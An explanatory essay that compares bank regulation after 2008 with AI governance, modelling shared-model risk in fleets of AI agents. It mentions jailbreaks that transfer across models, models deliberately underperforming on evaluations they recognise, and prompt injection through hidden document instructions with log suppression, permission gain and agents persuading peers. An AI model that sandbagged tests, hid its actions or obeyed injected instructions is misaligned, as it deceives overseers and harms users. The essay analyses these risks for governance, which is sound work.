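# Microprudential and macroprudential financial regulation as a model for AI governance

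## What microprudential and macroprudential regulation are, and how AI came into it

Microprudential regulation aims to keep each financial firm sound. Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the financial system as a whole working, including when it faces risks that no single firm can see or control. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors focused mostly on microprudential regulation. In that crisis, many banks got into trouble together, including some that had looked sound on their own. Governments responded with rules for the whole system, such as extra capital for the largest banks, stress tests that cover many banks at once, and safety margins that grow during a lending boom.

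Rules for AI are at an earlier stage than rules for banks. Most of them cover one model at a time. A developer or a government institute tests the model, usually before release, and somebody decides whether it is safe enough. But banks, hospitals and software firms all build on the same few models. Some writers have concluded that AI governance is now roughly where bank regulation was before 2008.

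### A bank's balance sheet

A simple example is a bank that owns $100 of assets: $40 of government bonds and $60 of loans to businesses. It paid for them with $95 of debt, mostly customers' deposits, and $5 of its owners' money. The $5 is its capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to the owners and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose money. Its leverage (assets divided by capital) is 20.

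Capital is a source of funding, and a bank has already spent it on loans and bonds like the rest of its money. It is not cash in a vault, as people often picture it. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013) therefore warn against talk of capital that banks "hold" or "set aside" in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer.

Now suppose borrowers fail to repay $3. Assets drop to $97, the debt is still $95, and capital falls to $2. Depositors have lost nothing, but leverage has risen from 20 to almost 49. If the loss had been $6, or 6% of the bank's assets, the bank would be insolvent, because it would own $94 and owe $95.

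Banks use so little of their owners' money because doing so raises the owners' return. If the bank makes $1 a year after interest, its owners earn 20% on their $5. If they had put in $10, they would earn only a little over 10%. The owners also cannot lose more than they put in, and any loss beyond that falls on depositors or on whoever insures the deposits.

A capital requirement limits how far owners can go in this direction. Regulators usually weight assets by risk before comparing them with capital. If the bonds count for nothing and the business loans count in full (a simplification), the bank has $60 of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 8.3%. The Basel Committee writes common standards for bank supervisors. In *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital standards* (2010), it raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to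 4.5% and added a 2.5% buffer, for a total of 7%. Unlike the minimum, the buffer can be run down in a bad year, but the bank must then hold back on dividends.

The bank in the example meets the 7% requirement at first. After losing $3, it has $2 of capital against $57 of loans, or 3.5%, which is too low. It can ask investors for more capital or shrink. To get back to 7% by shrinking alone, it would have to cut its loans by about half, from $57 to under $29.

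Risk weights can be wrong, so regulators also set a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without the weights. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) justifies it as protection against errors in measuring risk. Here that ratio starts at 5% and ends near 2%.

How much capital a bank needs depends on how much it could lose in a bad year. Banks estimate the average loss by multiplying the chance that a borrower defaults, the share of the loan lost in a default, and the amount outstanding. With a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss, $60 of loans should lose about 48 cents a year, which the bank covers through the interest it charges. Capital covers losses above that average. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) explains that the Basel formula uses the 99.9th percentile of losses and assumes that one common factor pushes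 many borrowers towards default together. Without such a factor, the losses on a large loan book would mostly average out.

### From the bank to the system

All of that concerns one bank. The word "macroprudential" dates from work on international bank lending in the late 1970s, but few people used it before the 2008 financial crisis, according to *The term "macroprudential"* (2010), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that serves central banks. Andrew Crockett, the BIS's general manager, gave the word a usable definition in his speech *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000). His colleague Claudio Borio made it more precise in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003).

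The two kinds of regulation differ first in their aims. A microprudential regulator tries to make each bank unlikely to fail, chiefly to protect its depositors. A macroprudential regulator tries to limit the output the economy loses to financial distress, so the collapse of a small bank, which matters fully to a microprudential regulator, may hardly matter to it. The sums at stake also differ. Crockett cited International Monetary Fund estimates that the direct costs of banking crises had exceeded 10% of GDP in more than a dozen cases over fifteen years. Borio added that even depositors who get all their money back bear some of the costs of a crisis as citizens.

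Both men compared the financial system to an investor's portfolio, in which each bank is one security. The macroprudential regulator is concerned with the loss on the whole portfolio, while the microprudential regulator looks at each security separately. Consider a hypothetical system of ten banks, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one bank fails, and practically no chance that all ten do. If the banks have all made the same loans and always fail together, the chance of any failure drops to 1%, but all ten then fail at once. A supervisor who examines the banks one by one would find the same 1% risk at each bank in both cases.

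The two approaches also differ on where risk comes from. The microprudential approach treats risk as exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the bank, which has to be sturdy enough to withstand it. The macroprudential approach treats risk as partly endogenous, meaning that the banks' own behaviour produces some of it. Crockett gave the example of lending in a recession. It is prudent for one bank to tighten its standards, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and borrowers who would have repaid their loans fail. Similarly, the bank above that wanted to halve its loan book will get a poor price if all the others are selling too.

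Crockett summed up the microprudential view as "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". He thought this standard was too strict, because an occasional bank failure does little harm and preventing all of them shelters badly run banks. He also thought that meeting it would not ensure stability, because what each bank does to stay sound can hurt the others. Borio likewise argued that the soundness of every bank is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable system.

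Crockett was explicit that microprudential and macroprudential regulation differ in their aim, not their tools, so macroprudential regulators do not necessarily need separate instruments. For example, a microprudential capital requirement that is the same for every bank becomes macroprudential when regulators raise it for banks whose failure would do more damage. On Borio's account, regulators would set the macroprudential requirement by first deciding how large a loss the whole system may risk, then giving each bank a share according to how much it adds to that loss. Crockett expected that the total requirement could be higher or lower as a result, depending on the size of the banks and how far they share exposures.

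These definitions are deliberately extreme, and both men said that real supervisors mixed the two. Even so, before 2008 some national supervisors, especially in the United States, did not accept important parts of the macroprudential case. By 2011, Clark and Large reported in *Macroprudential policy* wide acceptance that microprudential measures alone were not enough. The BIS's *Overview of Basel III and related post-crisis reforms* describes a "macroprudential overlay" on the ordinary capital rules. The overlay includes a buffer that banks build up during excessive growth and a surcharge for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would damage the system.

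### Risk across firms, and risk over time

Systemic risk is the risk that a shock disables a whole system and not only some of its members. It has two dimensions. The cross-sectional dimension is how risk is spread across firms at a given moment. Firms may have a common exposure, meaning that they depend on the same thing and one fault can hit them all at once, as when many banks have lent against the same kind of property. Firms may also be linked, for instance through loans between banks, so that one failure spreads to others by contagion.

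Borio argued that common exposures had done far more damage than contagion, the focus of much of the theory of his day. Failures such as Herstatt in 1974 or Barings in 1995 could in principle have spread through payment systems and interbank loans. But the crises with large and lasting costs, in Latin America, the Nordic countries, Japan and East Asia, hit banks that were all exposed to the same boom. He based this argument on history more than on measurements of the two channels, though he cited a study of Austrian banks that supported it. If he was right, this matters for AI, because cutting the links between firms does not remove a weakness they already share.

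The time dimension is how risk builds up. Crockett and Borio both noticed that the usual indicators look best near the peak of a boom, when the danger is greatest. Asset prices are high, lenders charge little extra for risky loans, and banks put little aside for losses. Crockett and Borio proposed that risk grows during the boom and only becomes visible in the recession, so banks should build up their defences while things go well. The received view had been that risk falls in booms and rises in recessions.

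Banks have little reason to do this unprompted. Borio asked whether anyone would expect a bank manager to accept a sure loss of market share in a boom for a distant hope of regaining it in a slump. He also thought market participants were fairly good at distinguishing riskier borrowers from safer ones but poor at judging whether overall risk had risen.

### Testing one model at a time

Model-level testing means evaluating one AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, usually before release. Testers check whether the model can do dangerous things, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. Red-teamers act as attackers and try to get past its safeguards with prompts. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, compare the results with thresholds in their own published policies and then release the model, add protections,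 or hold it back. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation, adversarial testing and the reporting of serious incidents for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act applies that phrase to individual powerful models, whereas in finance "systemic risk" refers to the financial system as a whole.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, says that such evaluations and company policies map "cleanly onto the microprudential side", because each concerns a single model or release decision. Nagaraj and Lee also use "microprudential" for the checks that a single firm makes on a model it relies on. In banking, these include closer scrutiny of models that drive bigger decisions, monitoring after a model goes into use, and criticism by people with the competence, incentive and influence to find faults and get them fixed.

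The label "microprudential" fits the method of these tests better than their aim. A test of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons is meant to protect the public at large, which is closer to Crockett's macroprudential objective than to the protection of depositors. But the test covers each model separately and leaves out what models have in common, which is characteristic of the microprudential approach. Mehta illustrates the resulting gap with a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak found in one company's system may work on similar systems elsewhere before any single company's review can respond.

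Better tests would not close this gap, because even a perfect test of a model would not show how many hospitals or payment systems depend on it, or whether competing models share its flaws. Tests do still need improving. Mehta cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise.

Extending governance beyond the model does not always make it macroprudential. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that downstream firms can add a good deal of capability by building a model into a larger system, and suggests that the providers of those systems also run evaluations and add safeguards. This would widen what gets tested, but each system would still be tested separately.

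### How the comparison came about

Financial economists were early to connect AI with financial regulation, but they studied how AI would affect finance rather than how financial regulation could inform AI governance. In 2022, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann argued in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that AI could destabilise the financial system by creating new extreme risks and amplifying old ones.

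The idea of governing AI itself on the model of macroprudential regulation reached a wide audience in August 2023. Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, called for "technoprudentialism" in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). They meant a mandate to find and reduce AI's threats to global stability without stifling innovation, and they likened it to the role of the Financial Stability Board, the BIS and the International Monetary Fund. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a one-page summary, added that such governance would sit "above" geopolitics. Bremmer and Suleyman borrowed a purpose and a type of institution from financial regulation, but no particular banking rule, and in their essay they criticized people for "shoehorning" AI into existing frameworks.

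A month later, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, explained why AI suits microprudential work better than macroprudential work. Day-to-day supervision has plenty of data and fairly stable rules, whereas systemic crises are rare, about one year in 43 for a typical rich country, and each differs from the last. They also warned that a few large AI vendors could leave market participants with similar beliefs and reactions. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the worry to supervisors, who may use the same models as the banks and miss the same things.

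*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the EU's macroprudential watchdog, the European Systemic Risk Board, links AI to familiar sources of financial crisis, including common exposures and irreplaceable suppliers. It also notes that the main AI developers are outside the reach of financial supervisors.

Two papers in the summer of 2026 made the comparison more specific. In July, Mehta claimed that frontier AI has the same structural problem as banking before 2008, and proposed AI counterparts for six parts of the post-crisis framework, starting with the models that developers use inside their own companies. In August, Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but wrote in their own names, examined fleets, which are populations of AI agents in use at the same time. The agents in a fleet often run on the same foundation model,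 a large general-purpose model. Nagaraj and Lee claimed that this shared model creates a risk that adding more agents cannot dilute, and that only prevention can reduce it.

Neither paper offers field evidence. Mehta reports no experiments, and Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers to illustrate the mathematics. The case for copying bank regulators therefore depends on how their tools have performed in banking and on whether AI has the features that make those tools work. The remaining questions are what the AI counterparts of exposure limits, capital surcharges, system-wide stress tests and other tools would look like in practice, and where the comparison fails, either because AI lacks something that banks have or because the tool did not work well for banks.

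## How banks that looked sound failed together

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. Five days earlier, it had told investors to expect a Tier 1 capital ratio of about 11%, up slightly from three months before. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, and the international minimum ratio was 4%. Lehman also reported $42 billion of funds it could draw on quickly, and leverage of 21, down from almost 32 in February.

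Like Lehman, Bear Stearns, Washington Mutual, Wachovia and Merrill Lynch failed or had to merge with government help in 2008. The New Republic's *More Stress Tests, Please* quotes Andrew Kuritzkes and Hal Scott's finding that the five firms' last reported capital ratios were between 12.3% and 16.1%. Those ratios include more kinds of capital than Tier 1, but even the lowest was about 50% above the minimum.

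One main explanation is that the ratios left out how banks affect each other when many of them come under pressure at once, which calls for a new kind of rule. The other is that the ratios were misleading and the banks simply had too little capital, which calls for stricter versions of the old rules.

### Forced sales

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, so its leverage is 20, the most its lenders or regulator will accept. If it loses 1, it has assets of 99 and capital of 4. That capital can support assets of only 80, so the bank has to sell 19 and use the money to repay debt.

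Suppose also that every 100 of sales lowers the price of these assets by 1%. If only this bank sells, the price falls by 0.19% and the bank loses another 0.15 on the 80 it still holds. It then sells about 3 more, and little after that.

If ten such banks each lose 1, they sell 190 between them and the price falls by 1.9%. Each bank then loses about 1.5 on its remaining 80, which is more than its original loss. Its capital is now about 2.5, enough to support assets of 50, so it must sell another 29. After three rounds of sales, each bank has about 0.5 of its original 5 in capital left. This calculation leaves out the discount on the assets sold. If sellers receive, on average, a price midway between those before and after each fall, all ten banks are insolvent by the third round.

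Each of the ten does what a supervisor of individual banks would want. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009), often known as the Geneva report, therefore calls the microprudential view that Crockett had criticized in 2000 a fallacy of composition. It gives a real example from 2002, when share prices fell so far that European life insurers came close to failing their solvency tests. British insurers, for instance, had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall. The insurers sold shares to reduce their exposure, which pushed prices down and again brought them closer to failing. Regulators eventually suspended the tests for several weeks. Insurers do not lend to each other as banks do, so holding the same shares was enough to spread the trouble.

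A bank could raise new capital instead of selling assets, but Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011) explain in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* why it often does not. A microprudential regulator has no reason to prefer new capital to shrinking, since either restores the bank's capital ratio. But the owners of a troubled bank would rather shrink, because new capital mainly benefits the bank's existing lenders by making their debt safer.

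When one bank shrinks, its competitors can take over its customers, but businesses cannot borrow when most banks shrink. Forced sales make this worse, because a bank that can earn 20% on a mortgage security bought at a distressed price will not lend to a business for much less.

Banks also have too little reason to build up capital in advance. Hanson and colleagues argue that short-term debt is cheap for a bank, and that the bank does not bear the harm its forced sales would do to other holders of the same assets. The traditional argument for capital rules was that deposit insurance tempts banks to gamble with the insurer's money. The argument from forced sales does not depend on deposit insurance, so it also applies to firms that take no deposits.

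### Losses on loans between banks

Central banks have run many simulations of the most familiar picture of a banking crisis, in which bank A cannot repay bank B, which then cannot repay bank C. According to Brunnermeier and colleagues, these simulations showed that it takes an implausibly large shock to bring down many banks this way.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May, an Oxford zoologist who had studied the stability of food webs, use a simple model that helps explain the result in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011). In the model, banks lend to each other at random, and a failed bank's losses fall on the banks that lent to it. Suppose a bank has capital of 4, loans to other banks of 20 and other assets of 80, and it loses a fifth of those other assets, or 16. Its capital covers 4, and the other 12 falls on its lenders. If each lender also has capital of 4, ten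 lenders would lose 1.2 each and survive, while two would lose 6 each and fail. More links therefore usually make the system safer, although a shock too large for the lenders to absorb will bring down more banks at once.

Losses on loans get smaller as more banks share them, but losses from falling asset prices grow as more banks fail, because each failed bank sells its assets and pushes prices down further for everybody. Haldane and May thought these price falls were "almost surely more important" than losses on loans. Their conclusion agrees with Borio's reading of earlier crises, though it comes from a deliberately simplified model.

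The simulations also have an important weakness: their banks do nothing while others default, whereas real banks try to withdraw their money before a default. Governments also did not treat direct losses as negligible in 2008, when worries about the links between firms contributed to the rescues of Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG.

### Runs by careful lenders

One way to get out first is to stop lending. Suppose bank B has lent to bank A and then loses money on something unrelated. B's sensible response is to lend less, including to A, which has done nothing wrong. If A cannot find the money elsewhere, it has to sell assets quickly, and to A, B's caution looks just like a run. Brunnermeier and colleagues say this is arguably what happened to Lehman, Bear Stearns and the British mortgage lender Northern Rock.

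Investment banks were especially vulnerable because they borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, the borrower sells a security and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a set price. The lender pays a little less than the security is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a haircut of 2%, a bank needs $2 of its own money to hold $100 of securities, so its leverage can reach 50. If lenders raise the haircut to 4%, its maximum leverage falls to 25, and it must double its capital or sell half of its securities. A rise from 20% to 21% would hardly matter. The danger is greatest after a boom, when haircuts are tiny and a small increase forces large sales. Those sales lower prices, which gives lenders a reason to raise haircuts again.

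Jarsulic (2012), in *Examining the Impact of the Proposed Rules to Implement Basel III*, told Congress that the repo debt of the main US securities dealers fell from a peak of $4.6 trillion to $2.4 trillion by the end of 2008. The five largest investment banks had funded an estimated 42% of their assets with repo in 2007. Lehman Brothers cut its assets from $786 billion to $600 billion in the six months to August 2008, which is why its leverage looked so much better just before it failed.

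Weak funding can also be invisible at any single bank. Brunnermeier and colleagues take an example from the economist Martin Hellwig. A saver puts money in a bank and may withdraw it at any time. That bank lends the money to a second bank for one week, the second lends it to a third for two weeks, and so on, until a fiftieth bank lends it to a customer for fifty weeks. Each bank may have to repay the money only about a week before it gets it back. But together the banks have made a loan of almost a year with money that the saver can withdraw today.

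Runs can spread between banks with no financial links if lenders think the banks are alike. When the Icelandic bank Glitnir collapsed in 2008, its rivals Landsbanki and Kaupthing soon followed. The collapse of Barings in 1995 did not set off runs on other banks, because a single trader had caused its losses and lenders had no reason to suspect the same at other banks.

### When every bank diversifies

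Supervisors like a bank to spread its money over many assets so that no single loss can sink it. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that this makes each bank safer but a systemic crisis more likely. Wagner circulated the paper in 2006, before the global financial crisis.

In a model by Haldane and May, diversification makes each bank safer but makes both more likely to fail together. There are two banks and two unrelated assets, and each asset has a 1% chance of falling so far that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If each bank instead splits its holdings equally between the two assets, its chance of failing drops to 0.02%. But the banks are now identical and always fail together, so the chance that both fail has doubled to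 0.02%. The added risk comes from cases where one asset does terribly and the other rather badly, which would have caused only one bank to fail before but now cause both to fail.

With N banks and N assets, where each asset has a chance p of such a fall, the chance that all the banks fail rises from p^N to (Np)^N/N!. For ten banks and a p of 1%, it rises about 2,800-fold, though from an extremely small starting point. The formula holds if an asset's value is equally likely to end up anywhere in its range, which is not true of real assets.

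Whether the trade is bad depends on how much worse it is for banks to fail together than separately. In the two-bank example, separate portfolios are better than identical ones only if a double failure costs more than about 200 times as much as a single one. Wagner also considers partial diversification. He finds that full diversification is no longer best when a systemic crisis has costs beyond those of the individual failures, and that the best amount of diversification can be very low.

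Haldane and May think banks became more alike before 2008. They relied more on short-term borrowing in financial markets, bought similar bundles of loans, and used the same kind of model to estimate how much they could lose. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), Nicholas Beale and colleagues, including May, studied the resulting conflict between banks and their regulator. Each bank wants the mix of assets that makes it safest, but the regulator wants banks to hold different mixes. The researchers suggested rewarding banks for diversifying in different ways, which might reduce the need for extra capital.

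This is the least settled part of the argument because the results depend on each model's assumptions. Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, found that diversification becomes harmful once about 2% of shocks come from a distribution in which extreme losses are fairly common. By contrast, in the model in *Systemic Risk Analysis of Multi-Layer Financial Network System Based on Multiple Interconnections* (2022), the whole system becomes riskier when banks concentrate their assets in one market. The physicist Neil Johnson, quoted in Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, objected to basing policy on toy models without rigorous statistical tests.

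### Were the banks just short of capital?

All of these mechanisms depend on banks being fragile enough that a small loss can push them into trouble. Some critics think this fragility was the real problem. Jarsulic, then chief economist of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, compared four large banks' losses with their tangible common equity. This is a stricter measure of capital that leaves out items such as preferred stock and goodwill.

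| Bank | Tangible common equity, mid-2007 | Losses | Losses plus government capital and debt guarantees, end of 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Mutual | 4.8% | 11.5% | – |
| Wachovia | 4.3% | almost 9% | – |
| Citigroup | 3.0% | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| Bank of America | 4.0% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

All figures are shares of the bank's tangible assets, and the losses run from mid-2007 to the second half of 2008. At Citigroup, the official capital ratio rose from 7.9% to 11.9% over this period, while the stricter measure fell from 3% to 1.3%. Jarsulic concluded that banks need equity of 20–25% of their assets, enough to absorb losses of more than 10% and still convince lenders they could survive more. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also thinks that banks have too little capital and that the promise of macroprudential tools is overstated.

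The critics have a good point, and the example of the ten banks supports it. If each bank had capital of 20 instead of 5, and a leverage limit of 5 instead of 20, it would have to sell only 4 after a loss of 1. The price would fall by 0.4%, each bank would lose about another 0.4, and the spiral would die out. A stricter rule for each bank, set without considering the system as a whole, would have prevented most of the damage.

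But the loss figures are not conclusive. For Washington Mutual and Wachovia, most of the losses are write-downs that the buyers made at the height of the crisis. They partly reflect a recession that the banks themselves had deepened by cutting back. The right amount of capital also depends on whether a regulator wants banks only to avoid failure or also to avoid having to shrink. Hanson and colleagues observe that markets may demand capital of 8% even in bad times. To lose 4% of its assets without having to shrink, a bank then needs 12% in good times. With losses of 7%, the IMF's estimate for US banks from 2007 to 2010, it needs 15%. They note that a bank needs much less capital just to avoid failure. Brunnermeier and colleagues add that permanently higher requirements would push lending towards unregulated firms. They also think that Northern Rock might have survived with the same assets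 if it had borrowed for longer, which a rule about capital alone would not have required.

I find it most plausible that thin capital made small losses dangerous, and that so many banks were in danger at once because they held the same kinds of assets and relied on short-term funding.

The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different priorities for AI. If thin capital was the main problem, the natural lesson is to test each model much more strictly before adding rules for the whole system. If the interactions mattered more, strict tests would leave much of the danger in place.

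Relying on stricter rules for individual firms is also harder to justify in AI than in banking. A bank's capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, including losses that other banks bring about. Passing a strict test gives a model no such reserve, so if the test missed a flaw that the model shares with its competitors, having passed does nothing to limit the damage when they all fail together.

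## What happens when many AI agents run on one model

A shared flaw can do more damage when the members of a system depend more strongly on the same things. The Basel formula for bank capital is based on a model of this shared dependence, and Nagaraj and Lee extend that model to fleets of AI agents.

### One common shock

Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, derived the model for a bank's loans. A borrower defaults if X falls below a fixed line, where

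X = √ρ·Y + √(1−ρ)·Z.

Y is a shock that hits every borrower, such as a recession, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both are standard normal variables, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers. Changing ρ does not change the spread of X, so the line for a borrower with a 1% chance of default is always at −2.326.

In a very large group, private luck averages out, and the share that fails depends only on the common shock:

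share failing = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √ρ·Y) / √(1−ρ)].

Here p is each member's chance of failing, N(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and N⁻¹ is the inverse of N. In a one-in-a-thousand bad state, Y is −3.090. At a correlation of 0.2, the common shock contributes 0.447 × −3.090 = −1.382, so a member fails if its private luck contributes less than −0.944. Dividing by √0.8 gives −1.056, and Z falls below that 14.5% of the time. At a correlation of 0.8, the common shock contributes −2.764, which is already below the failure threshold, so only the 16% of members with good enough private luck survive.

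| Correlation | Share failing in the median state | Share failing in a one-in-a-thousand bad state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.1% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.00001% | 84% |

Testing members one at a time would give the same result in all four systems, as it did with the ten hypothetical banks. A record of normal operation would be even more misleading. The system with a correlation of 0.8 is the most dangerous of the four, but it usually looks the safest because only about one member in ten million fails in the median state.

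Adding members beyond a hundred hardly lowers the share that fail in the bad state. At a correlation of 0.2, that share is about 15.1% for a hundred members, using Vasicek's correction for smaller groups, and 14.5% for an unlimited number.

Separate assessments can be summed under some conditions. Gordy (2002), in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, proved that a bank can set the capital for each loan without considering its other loans only if a single common factor drives all the correlations between loans and no loan is more than a tiny share of the total. He called the single-factor assumption "empirically untenable" because American and European borrowers, for instance, face different business cycles.

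Regulators used it anyway because, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision explained in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), accounting for each bank's whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. Under these rules, banks estimate each borrower's chance of default, and the Committee supplies the correlation. A test of one AI model can at best estimate p. Researchers have begun to measure how often different models fail together, but AI regulators have no agreed value of ρ for combining test results.

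### Expected harm from one agent

Nagaraj and Lee start with a single agent and adapt the formula that banks use for the average loss on a loan:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

The probability of harm grows with the number of steps the agent takes without a check. If each step independently has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1−h)^T. Severity is the size of the harm times 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance that somebody detects the harm in time and can repair it. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems that the agent can affect.

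An attacker can raise the chance of harm, the share of it that is unrecoverable, and the agent's reach all at once. For example, instructions hidden in a document can make an agent act harmfully while the attacker suppresses the logs that would reveal it and gains permissions that widen the agent's reach. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a customer-service agent, an attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, and from 4.7% to 91% over 12 steps. The unrecoverable share of the harm rises from 15% to 75%, and reach grows by a factor of 2.5. Multiplied together, these changes make expected harm about 240 times that of a normal session.

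A simulation of 500,000 sessions included attacks in 3% of them. Multiplying the averages of the three factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the actual average was $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. One session in a thousand lost more than $373,000, or 210 times the average. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% involved an attack.

The parameters are illustrative, and the simulation assumes that attacks raise the three factors together, so the results show only how far off an estimate could be if that assumption holds.

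### A larger fleet does not dilute a shared fault

For a fleet, Nagaraj and Lee assume that each agent's harm has two parts. One is a common shock of size M, which strikes the fleet with probability p. The other is the agent's own harm, which averages μ and is independent of what happens to the other agents. They measure the tail by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. If the shock has a probability of 5% or less, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches this value as the fleet grows:

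M·p/0.05 + μ.

In their example, M is 1, p is 3% and μ is 0.15. The common shock occurs in 3% of cases, all of them among the worst 5%, so three-fifths of the worst cases contain one. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an ordinary average of 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave an expected shortfall of 0.752. Without the common shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

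This theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that one shock can hit the whole fleet, but it is still useful for working out what would lower the floor. Adding agents would not lower it. If the operator instead splits the fleet equally among four models with unrelated faults, each with the same 3% chance of a shock, the expected shortfall drops from 0.75 to about 0.43, while the ordinary average stays at 0.18. The split does not reduce the expected shortfall if the four models have the same faults.

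Agents that share a model can still keep some of the benefit of size. In another simulation, Nagaraj and Lee calculated the loss per agent that a fleet would exceed 1% of the time. It was $2,245 for a single agent, $153 for 256 independent agents and $782 for 256 agents on the same model. They write that the shared-model fleet gets essentially no credit for diversification. This overstates their result, because the fleet's loss per agent is about a third of the single agent's, though it is five times that of the independent fleet.

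### Contagion between agents

A fault can also start in one agent and spread to others. To model this, Nagaraj and Lee use a result from the mathematics of epidemics. They assume that agents are linked at random, that a compromise starts at one random agent, and that it crosses each link independently with the same probability. The outcome depends on β, the average number of links per agent multiplied by the probability of transmission.

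With ten links per agent and an 8% chance of transmission, β is 0.8, and a compromise reaches about five agents on average, however large the fleet is. If the chance of transmission rises to 12%, β is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches 31% of the fleet. For any β above 1, the share S of a large fleet that such an outbreak reaches solves S = 1 − e^(−βS). When β is 2, S is 80%.

In Haldane and May's model, the links between banks divide a loss among them, but a compromise that spreads between AI agents passes in full to each agent it infects.

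If an attack starts in one place, cutting the fleet into 16 sealed segments would reduce the largest outbreak at a β of 2 from 80% of the fleet to 5%. But an attacker who can get into every segment would still reach 80%. The exact threshold also depends on links being random, and real networks may have hubs that make spreading easier.

Agents can also persuade each other. A compromised agent may ask another to do something and make the request look authorised. Nagaraj and Lee calculate a second β for persuasion from the number of agents each agent can address and the chance that they comply. The fleet is over the threshold if the two βs add up to more than 1. If β is 0.8 for technical links and 0.4 for persuasion, the fleet would pass an audit of its technical links even though an outbreak could reach 31% of its agents.

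This result holds only if an agent that has been talked into something can also spread the technical compromise. If it can only pass on the request, a fleet crosses the threshold only when one of the two numbers exceeds 1 by itself, and the fleet in the example is below the threshold.

### Agents that defer to each other

Agents on different models can still fail together if they respond to each other. Nagaraj and Lee assume that each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own. A constant λ multiplies the average harm of the fleet by 1/(1−λ), so a λ of 0.6 raises the floor in the earlier example from 0.75 to 1.875. Without a common shock, a constant λ only raises the average, and the outcome for a large fleet is still predictable.

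That changes if agents defer to each other more under stress. In another example, the agents share no model and no shock, but λ is 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 in the 3% of cases when conditions are bad. The agents' own harm is 0.15, so their average harm is 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 in normal conditions and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 in bad ones. The expected shortfall is 0.292, compared with an ordinary average of 0.173. Neither adding agents nor running more kinds of model reduces the shortfall.

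Separating the agents into groups that do not interact helps, but the gap shrinks slowly as the number of groups grows. With 64 groups, about a tenth of it remains. For separation to work, the groups must also face unrelated conditions, and a market-wide panic would affect all of them.

There is little evidence that agents behave like this. Nagaraj and Lee cite *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), in which language models took a herding test previously given to finance professionals. The models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Models instructed to maximise profit did start to follow the crowd when that was profitable. Deference therefore seems to depend on operators' instructions, but nobody has tested whether it rises under stress.

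An operator would also struggle to tell from loss data whether common shocks, contagion or deference caused a failure, since all three make agents fail together. The cause matters because using different models helps most with common shocks, while contagion calls for segmentation and deference calls for changing how agents interact. Nagaraj and Lee add that an operator may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none, which is far too few to estimate p.

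### Is prevention the only defence against irreversible harm?

The monograph's strongest claim concerns harm that nobody can undo, such as an irrevocable payment or a destroyed database. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no amount of detection or repair can make this risk acceptable, and that AI has no equivalent of bank capital to absorb the loss afterwards. That leaves prevention, which means removing the agent's ability to take such actions.

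The proof assumes that each catastrophic act costs at least a fixed amount, and that review and repair don't change its cost or probability. In the example, the minimum cost is $50,000 and the probability is about 0.6% per session. The expected shortfall over the worst 1% of sessions is then at least 0.6 × $50,000, or about $30,000, which exceeds the firm's $2,500 limit. The simulated shortfall is $148,000, because most catastrophic acts cost more than the minimum.

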